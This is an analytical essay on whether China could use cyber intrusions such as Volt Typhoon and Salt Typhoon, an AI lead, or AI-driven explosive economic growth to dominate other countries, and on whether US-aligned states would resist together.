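Microsoft and the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries exposed the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon in May 2023. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates its activity to mid-2021 and lists victims on the US mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis.

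American agencies were more certain by February 2024, when they published *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* through CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. They had found the group in communications, energy, transport and water companies, and in some networks it had kept its access for at least five years. It repeatedly stole passwords but did little else, which is unusual for spies. Most of the access was to office networks, but in one confirmed case the hackers had reached a control system, which operates physical equipment, and could have moved on to a second.

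The Washington Times (2026) reports that US intelligence agencies link the group to China's armed forces and believe it wants to slow an American mobilisation if China invades Taiwan. America's allies are either less exposed or less sure how exposed they are. In the 2024 advisory, Canada rated the direct threat to its infrastructure as probably lower than the threat to US infrastructure, but expected American blackouts to spread across the border. Australia and New Zealand said only that they could be vulnerable.

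Removing the hackers has been difficult. A US official said in 2025 that the campaign was "not successful", according to The Record's *New CISA initiative aims for critical infrastructure to operate offline during cyberattacks*. But Rob Lee, who runs the security company Dragos, said in early 2026 that the group was still active and that there were compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find". In The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, he says the largest electricity companies can find the intruders, but many water utilities never will. Dragos sells security services to utilities, so it benefits when they are worried, but later findings support Lee. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a three-year operation against government, defence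 and infrastructure networks. NSA (2026) warns that several Chinese groups now share large networks of hijacked devices and keep replacing the ones that governments shut down.

Since May 2026, CISA has told infrastructure operators to assume that attackers "will have some access" to their control networks in a conflict, and to practise running essential services while cut off from the internet, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

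China denies any involvement. A Chinese government cybersecurity centre claimed in 2024 that Volt Typhoon was an American invention.

### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is mainly a spying campaign. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that its hackers broke into hundreds of companies, including AT&T and Verizon, to collect phone records and intelligence on senior US officials. T-Mobile mostly escaped because it noticed the intrusion early. Its security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre in Washington state and cut the compromised machine's cable.

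Congressional investigators reported in August 2026 that three Chinese state-owned phone companies still had equipment and connections in the United States despite earlier bans. Data travelling to Salt Typhoon's servers had passed through one of their networks, according to *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Experts quoted in *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026), a Chinese state media article, say the accusation misunderstands how global communications work. Their objection to the routing evidence is reasonable, because data crosses many companies' networks without those companies knowing its purpose, but it does not clear China of the hacking, which agencies from 13 countries blamed on Chinese state-sponsored groups in 2025.

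MeriTalk reports that the US intelligence agencies' 2025 threat assessment describes only one of the two campaigns, Volt Typhoon, as preparation for attack. But hackers can later use the same access for a different purpose. A hacker who can copy a phone company's records may also be able to shut down part of its network.

### From access to obedience

To coerce another country with this access, China would need five things to be true:

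1. It has access to systems that matter.
2. The access survives until China needs it.
3. China could do severe damage with it.
4. China can make the threat known without losing the access.
5. The victim would yield rather than retaliate.

The first is true of the United States. Dragos has also found a group that breaks into utilities and hands the access to Volt Typhoon. That group has targets in Europe, South Korea, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia. There is much less public evidence about countries such as Brazil, perhaps only because fewer people have looked.

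Individual footholds often disappear when a company replaces its equipment or changes its passwords, but China can keep adding new ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese hackers gain 20 footholds a year in American utilities and defenders remove 30% of them each year. The total would settle at about 67, because defenders would then remove about 20 a year, as many as the hackers add. China could therefore count on having access somewhere, but not at a particular port in a particular week.

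The best evidence of the damage cyberattacks can do comes from Ukraine. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers, and engineers restored it within six hours by going to substations and working the switches by hand. A second attack a year later cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. On the morning of the 2022 invasion, Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine, and in December 2023 it shut down the country's largest mobile operator, with about 24 million customers, for several days. By comparison, Russian missiles and drones destroyed about nine gigawatts of generating capacity in three months of 2024, roughly half of what Ukraine had needed at the previous winter's peak.

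Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov (2019) studied cyberattacks during the fighting in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2016 and found no sign that they affected events on the battlefield. One possible explanation, from Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), is that hackers want to act quickly, do a lot of damage and keep control of the effects, but improving one of these usually makes another worse. The NotPetya attack of 2017 did about $10 billion of damage because it spread by itself, but this also meant that it reached Russian companies.

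Chinese cyberattacks on American utilities might do more damage than Russia's did in Ukraine. China has had years to prepare and probably has more hackers, and Americans have less practice than Ukrainians at living without power. If China disrupted hundreds of utilities at once, repair crews and spare parts would run short. Nobody has tried an attack on that scale, so the Ukrainian record does not rule out severe damage.

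The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017), argue that a coercive threat must be clear and credible, and must leave the victim confident that it will be safe if it complies. Cyber threats do badly on all three requirements. If Beijing named the power stations it could switch off, their owners would look for the hackers and remove them. If it stayed vague, Washington might not believe the threat or understand what Beijing wanted. Even if Washington complied, China could not easily prove that it had left the networks. Borghard and Lonergan conclude that cyber operations are weak tools of coercion by themselves, though they can support other kinds of force.

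A country can get around part of this problem. American officials publicised Volt Typhoon, so China did not have to. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had made ambiguous remarks at a private meeting in Geneva linking the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and that the Americans present took the remarks as an admission and a warning. A country with 67 footholds could also use up two or three in a demonstration and keep the rest.

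States have seldom yielded to such pressure. *Cyber Strategy* (2018), by Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness, examined 192 cyber operations between rival states and found that only about one in twenty won a concession. Many of those operations were spying and did not seek a concession, so the figure understates what a deliberate attempt might achieve. But some deliberate attempts have failed too. In 2022 Iran attacked Albania's government computers because Albania was sheltering an Iranian opposition group. Albania expelled Iran's diplomats and let the group stay. The same year, criminals paralysed Costa Rica's tax and customs systems for weeks and demanded up to $20 million, but the government refused to pay.

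Companies often pay ransoms to hackers. Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the US East Coast, paid $4.4 million in 2021 because a longer shutdown would have cost far more. China might similarly use its access to win small concessions from a government that would never give up an alliance.

Retaliation is less certain than one might expect. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in survey experiments that Americans are less willing to use military force in response to a cyberattack than to a bombing that does the same damage. Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue in *The Cyber Gap* that the United States lacks a credible deterrent against Chinese hacking. That seems right for break-ins, which have had few consequences for China, but the United States would be more likely to retaliate for a long blackout in which people died.

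### What an AI lead could change

AI models can now find software flaws much faster than people. One such model, Claude Mythos Preview, can find flaws without human help and combine several into an attack. Anthropic gave selected partners access to it in April 2026. The company argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built it first, Beijing could have used it to get deeper into American infrastructure. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days, so the state could learn of many flaws before they are fixed.

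Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. Microsoft repaired more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the number, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Smaller developers are struggling to keep up. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers a review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The review counted 217 as fixed and another 4,866 that maintainers had been told about. Only about 4% had been fixed, though that share should rise as maintainers work through the list. Even after a flaw is fixed, each utility must install the repair, and some run equipment whose makers no longer issue repairs.

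Encryption may be at risk too. It protects software updates and remote logins as well as messages, so a country that could secretly break it might get into many networks at once. In November 2026 Anthropic published an attack, discovered by an unreleased Claude model, on some of the mathematics behind codes meant to resist quantum computers. The attack itself requires a quantum computer, and *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, 2026) reports that experts are not alarmed. Anthropic and OpenAI have also told the US government about weaknesses they found in cryptography. In a joint December statement, they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings. If a Chinese laboratory made such a discovery first, it might tell only the Chinese government.

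AI could also let China manage far more intrusions. Volt Typhoon's hackers study each victim and return for years to check that their access still works, which takes a lot of skilled labour. If AI agents did this work, China could prepare attacks on hundreds of utilities in dozens of countries, and might control the effects better than Russia did.

### The defender's case

Defenders can use the same tools. With Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. AI can also monitor a network for unusual behaviour, which might let a small water company find intruders its own staff could never have found. The table extends the earlier example to hypothetical cases in which better AI doubles the number of footholds China gains, the share that defenders remove, or both.

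| Who has the better AI | New footholds a year | Share removed each year | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 30% | 67 |
| Both sides | 40 | 60% | 67 |
| Only China | 40 | 30% | 133 |
| Only the defenders | 20 | 60% | 33 |

If both sides have equally good AI, China gains nothing. Defenders currently have the better models, since the best Chinese open-weight models are six to seven months behind in hacking. A Chinese lead would reverse this. Even a short lead could matter more here than on the other pathways, because hackers who get in during those six months may keep their access for years. But defenders who catch up can use their own AI to look for those hackers. Defenders can also limit the damage without AI, for example by keeping manual controls and spare electrical transformers.

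### Delaying a war and controlling a distant country

Prepositioned access is most useful to China for delaying American forces on their way to a war over Taiwan. The US military depends on civilian railways, ports, phone networks and power companies, and China would need to disrupt them only for a short time. The main CSIS war games mostly lasted three to four weeks, so a week's delay could keep arriving forces out of a quarter of the campaign or more. The delay would probably affect reinforcements and supplies more than the submarines and aircraft already in the region.

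The access could also help deter intervention. A US president already unsure about fighting for Taiwan would have to consider blackouts at home. China would not have to demand anything explicitly, and the president could stay out without admitting that the threat had worked. But if China caused the blackouts before the United States had decided, it might anger Americans enough to bring them into the war. *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the organisers of one exercise also worry about milder attacks, which would disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taipei without starting open conflict.

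Controlling Brazil or Germany would require a threat that lasted for years. Each attack would show the victim which systems were vulnerable, and the victim would repair or replace them and get help from other countries. China would have to find new ways in faster than the victim closed the old ones, and do the same in every other country it wanted to control. A large and lasting AI lead might make that possible for a while against poorly defended countries. Even then, Beijing could only punish a government that disobeyed. Albania endured Iran's cyberattacks, and Iran had no troops there to force it to comply.

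## Outgrowing the rest of the world

China could become globally dominant by growing its economy until it dwarfed all the others. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether the country that leads in AI could grow until it produced nearly everything the world makes. That country would gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative and leaves out military responses.

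His argument applies once AI and robots can do nearly all work, including physical work. Today a country can spend extra income on factories, but it cannot quickly add people to work in them. If machines can do the work, the country can buy them along with the factories. It can then spend the extra income on more AI and robots, which raise output again, and growth speeds up.

### Growth that speeds up

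In ordinary exponential growth, an economy grows by the same percentage every year, however large it becomes. If one economy produces twice as much as another and both grow by 2% a year, the larger one produces 67% of their combined output today and will still produce 67% in a century.

Davidson's alternative is hyperbolic growth, in which an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. If it starts with output Y₀, its output after t years is

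Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. If k is 0.01, the economy with 2 units starts by growing at 2% a year and the economy with 1 unit at 1%. After 45 years, the bottom of the fraction is 0.1 for the larger economy (1 − 0.01 × 2 × 45) and 0.55 for the smaller one. Their outputs are therefore 20 and about 1.8.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
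|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 45 | 20 | 1.8 | 92% |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 98% |

The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50, which is impossible. The equation can describe only the years before the economy runs short of something, such as energy or land.

If two economies follow the same accelerating growth path, the larger one is also ahead in time. Davidson imagines one economy that is 50% larger than the other. At today's growth of about 3% a year, it is 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader becomes 128 times as large as the other economy. A six-month lead would matter much less unless growth became far faster. It would make a country about 40% larger if output doubled every year, and 64 times as large if output doubled every month.

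### Trade and the halfway mark

Davidson first considers the objection that countries which trade with one another grow like one large economy. Suppose China produces 1 unit of output and all other countries together produce 5, roughly the present ratio. With the same equation and k, the others would produce 20 units after 15 years and China about 1.2. China's share of world output would fall from 17% to under 6%.

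Davidson concludes that a country can outgrow the rest of the world only if it, or a trading bloc it belongs to, produces more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce slightly more than half. China produces 16.6%, down from a peak of 18.5% in 2021, according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures in Statistics Times (2026). Adding Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, all founders of China's new AI organisation, brings the share to about 22%.

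But the equation assumes that every country gets the new AI at once. If China had it first, China might pass half of world output before other countries could start using it. Davidson compares this with Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If China's output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be about 61%, or two-thirds using Davidson's slightly higher estimate of its present share.

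The comparison with Britain is weaker than it looks, because Britain took four centuries and much of its rise came before industrialization. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that Britain had about 3% of world output in 1700 and 9% in 1870. A similar threefold rise would take China to only about 37%.

China's economy would have to grow fivefold to produce half of world output if other economies did not grow. The table shows how fast it would have to grow to do this within leads of different lengths.

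| How long China has the new AI to itself | Growth needed, at a yearly rate | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | about 2,400% | under 3 months |
| 1 year | about 400% | 5 months |
| 2 years | about 125% | 10 months |
| 5 years | about 38% | just over 2 years |
| 10 years | about 18% | just over 4 years |

Davidson estimates that soon after AI can do all work, the stock of factories, robots and other equipment could double in about a year. At that speed China would need a lead of two years and four months. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible, because the AI might be far better than human researchers by then.

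China's growth advantage over the rest of the world is still small. The IMF forecast 2026 growth of 4.4% for China (China Daily, 2026) and 3.1% for the world (Fortune, *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns*, 2026). If that gap persisted, China would need about a century to reach half of world output.

China starts from a much better position in industry. It had about 29% of world manufacturing output in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It also generates about a third of the world's electricity, and the International Federation of Robotics reports that it installed more than half of all new industrial robots in 2024. Existing factories would have to build the first of the new robots, so these shares may be a better guide than total output. To pass half of world manufacturing, China would only have to increase its manufacturing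 output to two and a half times its current level, which would take about 16 months if output doubled every year.

### Doing without foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs. In Davidson's example, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make advanced chips alone. If trade stopped suddenly, he suggests, every country's output might fall by two-thirds, but a country that produced more than half of world output before would still do so afterwards. It could threaten to stop trading unless others accepted a deal that let it keep pulling ahead. Or it could reduce its trade gradually and accept slower growth for a while. If output were doubling every few months, the delay would be short.

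This reply works only if the leader loses no more than the others do. If the leader has 55% of world output and loses two-thirds of it, while the others lose a third of theirs, its share would fall to 38%. China makes a wider range of goods than any other country, but it still needs some foreign technology, especially chipmaking machines, and it imports most of its oil and iron ore. It would have to replace the technology before a break. AI might speed that up, but it can't add to China's iron ore deposits.

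### Keeping the technology at home

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Other countries can copy what the leader has to discover for itself, which is partly why China and Japan once grew much faster than the United States. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to imitate just by announcing it with a graph of how performance improved with longer computation. Imitators can also use distillation, or buy a robot and take it apart to see how it works.

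The leader's own companies would also spread the technology, because they could make a lot of money selling it. Davidson expects that if American companies had the best AI, they would use it to instruct German workers in German factories, and the resulting robots would be in Germany. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so he expects most manufacturing to be abroad too, even if the country had a large lead in AI.

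Governments have tried before to keep technology from spreading to other countries. Starting in the 1780s, England restricted the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad, and workers left anyway. Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*).

Copying might be too slow to help other countries catch up this time. If the leader's AI invented things 100 times as fast as people do, and foreign engineers still took a year to work out how a new robot was made, the robot would be long out of date by the time they finished. Foreign engineers with good AI of their own would be much faster, so a lot depends on whether other countries' AI is months or years behind.

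Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies form a bloc and extend today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. China would then be one of the countries left behind.

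If China led, Beijing would find it easier than Washington to order such an effort. It already licenses exports of rare earths and some battery technology, and it could forbid engineers to travel or companies to publish their models. China would also need foreign factories less, since it has so many of its own. But Chinese companies compete fiercely with one another, and many now give away the weights of their best models. Local governments that want growth and tax revenue might help companies evade a ban, as they have sometimes done with other orders from Beijing.

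China's reliance on exports makes a ban more expensive. Its foreign trade in 2025 was 45.47 trillion yuan, of which 18.48 trillion was imports, according to official figures in CGTN (2026). Exports were therefore about 27 trillion yuan, or roughly 19% of the country's output. The Congressional Research Service says that China's industrial policies lead it to make far more than its people buy, and that it depends on exports for growth.

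Beijing could keep selling cars and clothes while it withheld the robots that made them. If it needed more robots at home, its factories could build them instead of goods for export. The switch would take time, and China would still have to sell something abroad to pay for oil and iron ore. Beijing could probably enforce an export ban better than Washington could, but China would lose more from one in the early years, when it would do most to preserve China's lead.

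### Would allies join?

Davidson's last objection is that members of a bloc may not trust one another. If 100 people have equal shares of world output, 51 of them can outgrow the other 49 by trading only among themselves. But 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the bloc.

Davidson replies that members might take the risk anyway, or find ways to use AI to make binding promises. He puts more weight on the possibility that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and on the fact that a single country has a government that can stop part of its economy from breaking away. The second point would help China if it could pass the halfway mark alone. If it needed Russia and Brazil as partners, they would have to trust it not to abandon them later, and they do not share an ideology with China as many American allies do with the United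 States.

### Resources in space

A country could also gain by taking resources in space that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have vastly more energy than all the others. Davidson is unsure whether this would make a large economy dominant or only keep it dominant. A country with 60% of world output would keep the same share if it took 60% of the resources in space, but its share would rise if being first let it take 90%.

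Even a share of space resources proportional to its output would make the leader's advantage last longer. Growth from new technology must eventually slow as there is less left to discover, and the countries behind would then catch up technologically. But if the leader had 90% of world output when it expanded into space, and took 90% of the resources there, the others would still have far less energy even after copying all its technology. This is the best argument that a Chinese economic lead could become permanent.

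Expansion into space is also the most remote part of the case. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory there, though a country that was already dominant might ignore it. Rivals would see the launches and could race to claim their own share or attack the equipment. China is behind in space for now, as the slow growth of its satellite networks shows.

### Would growth explode at all?

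Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much, as Davidson acknowledges. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023 and defined explosive growth as a rise in world output of more than 30% in a year. They found that standard theories predict explosive growth if AI can replace workers in most or all tasks. The growth rate can keep rising only with increasing returns, meaning that when an economy doubles everything it invests in, its output more than doubles.

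In their version, new technology supplies some of that return and additional machines supply the rest. Research contributes less as new ideas get harder to find. Using an estimate of how much harder, they calculate that growth would keep accelerating if doubling the number of machines and AI workers, with no new technology, raised output by more than about 60%. The natural guess is that output would double, because a second identical factory should make as much as the first.

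Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even, with low confidence. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040. In the same debate, Daniel Kokotajlo predicted superintelligence in 2027.

The main reason for doubt is what economists call weak links. If AI makes 99 of the 100 steps in building a house almost free, the last step still limits how many houses a country can build. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the Journal of Economic Perspectives, summarises the economist Charles Jones's argument. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor computers changed that rate for long. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early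 1970s, but users' productivity has not risen nearly as much. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI that replaced all mental work would raise output by 19%, which is less than 1% a year if spread over two decades.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) simulates what happens as automation continues. If AI follows the pattern of past automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks that people do. Jones and Tonetti describe the numbers as preliminary.

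Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, get a much earlier date. In their simple simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth explodes within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. The two groups disagree mainly about how soon machines can do the bottleneck tasks, and past data cannot settle that.

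The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, the AI chapter of the 2026 Economic Report of the President, lists estimates that AI will raise the level of output by between 1% and more than 45%, mostly over about ten years. These estimates all assume that AI can replace only some human labour. For AI that could do every task, the chapter cites a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson in which output grows by 45% a year, but mostly leaves such AI outside its scope. The low estimates are therefore weak evidence against Davidson, whose argument starts from AI that can do nearly everything.

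Today's AI has had much smaller effects. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying rise in share prices. The effect of construction is small because the United States imports most of the equipment, which fits Davidson's expectation that much of the physical production will happen outside the leading country. Furman, a former economic adviser to President Obama, sees signs of higher productivity but calls them "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also finds small effects so far.

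In July 2026 Furman told Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, that he expected AI to raise American productivity growth from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, not the 10% that some in Silicon Valley imagine. An extra percentage point a year would make little difference to the balance of power. If only China gained it for 30 years, and growth were otherwise equal everywhere, China's share of world output would rise from 16.6% to about 21%.

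China could also outgrow poor countries without outgrowing rich ones. The economics blog ChatGDP predicts that poor countries will adopt AI in production about ten years late, because labor there is cheap and machines are expensive. If a fully automated economy grew by 18% a year, it would become about five times as large during a ten-year delay. Both the United States and China are leaders in the blog's model, so China would gain economic weight relative to African countries but not relative to the United States.

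### From output to control

A country with most of the world's output would still have to get other countries to obey it. The United States could not dictate to the Soviet Union in 1945 and cannot dictate to Russia today, despite having a far larger economy both times.

No country has ever had a share of world output above 90%. If China had 92% and spent 2% of its output on its armed forces, it would outspend all other countries combined, even if they spent 20% of theirs. It could afford to build the hardware for a disarming nuclear strike, if its rivals gave it time. It could also offer foreign governments and companies more money than anyone else could, and some would accept.

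Trade would give China less control over other countries than its size suggests. To outgrow them, China would have to keep its technology from spreading by selling less of it abroad, which would also make them less dependent on it. It could not, for example, threaten to cut off robots it had never supplied. China could reduce this problem by running AI services from its own data centres and selling finished goods but not the machines that make them. Its customers would then have something to lose, but they would also have products to study and income to invest in their own industries.

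Other countries would notice, because China would need new power stations, mines and ports to multiply its industrial output, and satellites could photograph them. If output doubled every year, its rivals might have only a year or two to respond. In that time they could withhold oil, iron ore and chipmaking machines, which China would need most while it was still building.

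## The combined weight of US-aligned states and whether they would resist together

An American embargo on a fast-growing China would achieve much less if Australia kept selling it iron ore and the Netherlands and Japan kept selling it chipmaking machines. Whether other states could stop China in time therefore depends on their combined weight and on whether they would use it together.

### How the measure changes the picture

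The table gives rough sizes relative to China, so 2 means twice as large. The allies counted are the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan, although Taiwan has no defence treaty with the United States.

| Measure | United States alone | Allies alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at market prices, 2025 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Output at purchasing power parity, 2025 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
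| Manufacturing, 2023 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Military spending, 2024 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Chipmaking capacity of all kinds, 2022 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Merchant shipbuilding, 2024 | under 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 7 | under 2 | 7 to 9 |

The output figures come from the IMF and the military ones from SIPRI. Purchasing power parity adjusts for China's lower prices.

The United States alone is smaller than China on four of the seven measures, but the United States and its allies together are larger on all of them except shipbuilding. Without the United States, the allies would roughly match or exceed China on most measures, but probably not on AI compute.

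The military spending figures overstate the coalition's lead. After adjusting for lower Chinese prices and items missing from Beijing's official budget, Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute estimated that China spent $711 billion in 2022, not far below what America spent. By that estimate, most of the coalition's lead comes from America's allies.

Some popular measures of AI strength are even less reliable. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, American private investment in AI was nearly 12 times China's in 2024, while China received nearly 70% of the world's AI patents. The investment figure leaves out heavy Chinese state funding, and the patent figure counts trivial and important inventions equally.

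In *Underestimating China* (2025), Kurt Campbell and Rush Doshi, who worked on Asia policy in the Biden administration, argue that the United States can match China's scale only together with its allies. By their count, a group of American allies and partners, including India, has $60 trillion of output to China's $18 trillion, about half of world manufacturing to China's third, and roughly twice China's military spending. They concede that this advantage is largely theoretical unless the members coordinate. Counting India is generous, since it has no alliance with the United States and buys many of its weapons from Russia.

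The coalition's margin is narrowest in manufacturing, which matters most in a long war or a race to build robots. Without Europe and Canada, its manufacturing ratio would fall from 1.6 to about 0.9. If all the allies took part but a third of the allies' factories were unavailable, the ratio would be about 1.3.

### Where the compute figures come from

Anthropic's figures for Huawei, 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, come from Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025). McGuire multiplied the rated performance of each company's chips by the number it was likely to make. Both figures are his high estimates, which assume Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. With half as many chips, its computing power would be under 3% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

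Epoch AI reached a similar result in September 2026 by estimating how much memory Huawei could obtain for its chips. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Nvidia's output is equivalent to 23 million H100s. This puts Huawei's share at just under 4%, or about 6% at the top of Epoch's range. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its share might stay around 1% through 2028.

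Comparing Huawei with Nvidia exaggerates the compute gap between China and the United States, because China also has American chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and estimates of Chinese production to track where chips end up, estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at 9 to 1.

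Anthropic's figure of an elevenfold advantage, which it credits to an outside study, is based on Washington tightening its restrictions, yet it is only a little above these estimates of the present gap. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States would obtain 31 times as much compute as China in 2026, but only if it banned all AI chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. If Washington instead approved sales of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip designed for China, the ratio would fall below 4 to 1. In the most permissive case, China would gain slightly more compute than the United States.

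Counting chips without weighting them by computing power makes China look much stronger. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025, only about three times China's 4.6 million. CSIS argues that the totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one place to support a leading laboratory. If five American companies each held a fifth of the country's 72 units of compute, and Beijing pooled China's 10, the Chinese project would have about 70% as much compute as each American company. China has not yet concentrated its chips in this way. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

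The allies own little of this compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that Britain, Germany and Japan now play marginal roles, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have only about 5% of the world total in 2031. But America's lead depends on TSMC and its Dutch and Japanese suppliers. An American president who fell out with these allies could lose much of the chip supply behind the 72%.

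The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls that lead fragile because the American grid, permit rules and local politics increasingly limit where companies can build data centres.

### Why states with enough power may not use it

States balance when they arm or form alliances against a country that threatens to become dominant. They hedge when they keep good relations with both sides in case either wins or lets them down. They free-ride when they leave other states to mount the resistance that protects them all.

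Suppose ten countries must each decide whether to spend $10 billion on resisting China, and each contribution saves every one of the ten $2 billion in expected losses. If all ten pay, each saves $20 billion, for a net gain of $10 billion. But a country that refuses while the other nine pay saves $18 billion and spends nothing. Every government therefore has a reason to refuse, although all ten would be worse off if nobody paid than if everyone did. A very large country may pay anyway because its own losses would be so great, as the United States has often done.

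The historical evidence is mixed on how often states overcome this problem. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth et al., 2007) examined eight international systems spanning more than 2,000 years, including the one Qin conquered, and found no general tendency for power to return to balance. Threatened states often failed to cooperate or misjudged which neighbour was most dangerous, and a conqueror that could govern the land it took became harder to stop.

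Jack Levy and William Thompson studied five centuries of alliances in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010). European great powers often allied against the strongest land power on their continent. They allied much less often against the leading sea power, and were more likely to ally with it. When that sea power was especially dominant, opposing coalitions were fewer and smaller. Levy and Thompson argue that this was because sea powers wanted markets more than they wanted their rivals' territory.

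Their finding is a reason to doubt that the whole world would resist a Chinese bid for dominance. India disputes its land border with China, and Japan and the Philippines dispute islands and nearby seas with it, so all three have reason to treat China as a territorial threat. China looks more like a distant trading power to Brazil or Germany. Countries like these, which China would have to overrule to go from regional hegemony to global dominance, may therefore be among the last to balance against it.

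Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats, not simply against power. A state looks more threatening if it is strong, close, well equipped to attack and apparently hostile. Several of China's neighbours see all four features in it. In *Hedging on Hegemony* (2025), Walt concludes that a Chinese bid for hegemony even in Asia would probably fail. He wants the United States to help its Asian partners balance against China while working with China on a more stable regional order.

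Walt is probably right about a China about as strong as it is today. A large lead in AI could make resistance harder and persuade some neighbours that it was hopeless. The lead would also make China look more threatening, so others might arm faster. Vietnam, which fought China in 1979 and now trades heavily with it, could reasonably respond in either way.

### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

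The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips and energy for AI. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore signed its declaration at the start. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed in January 2026, and India in February. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, attended the launch but did not sign.

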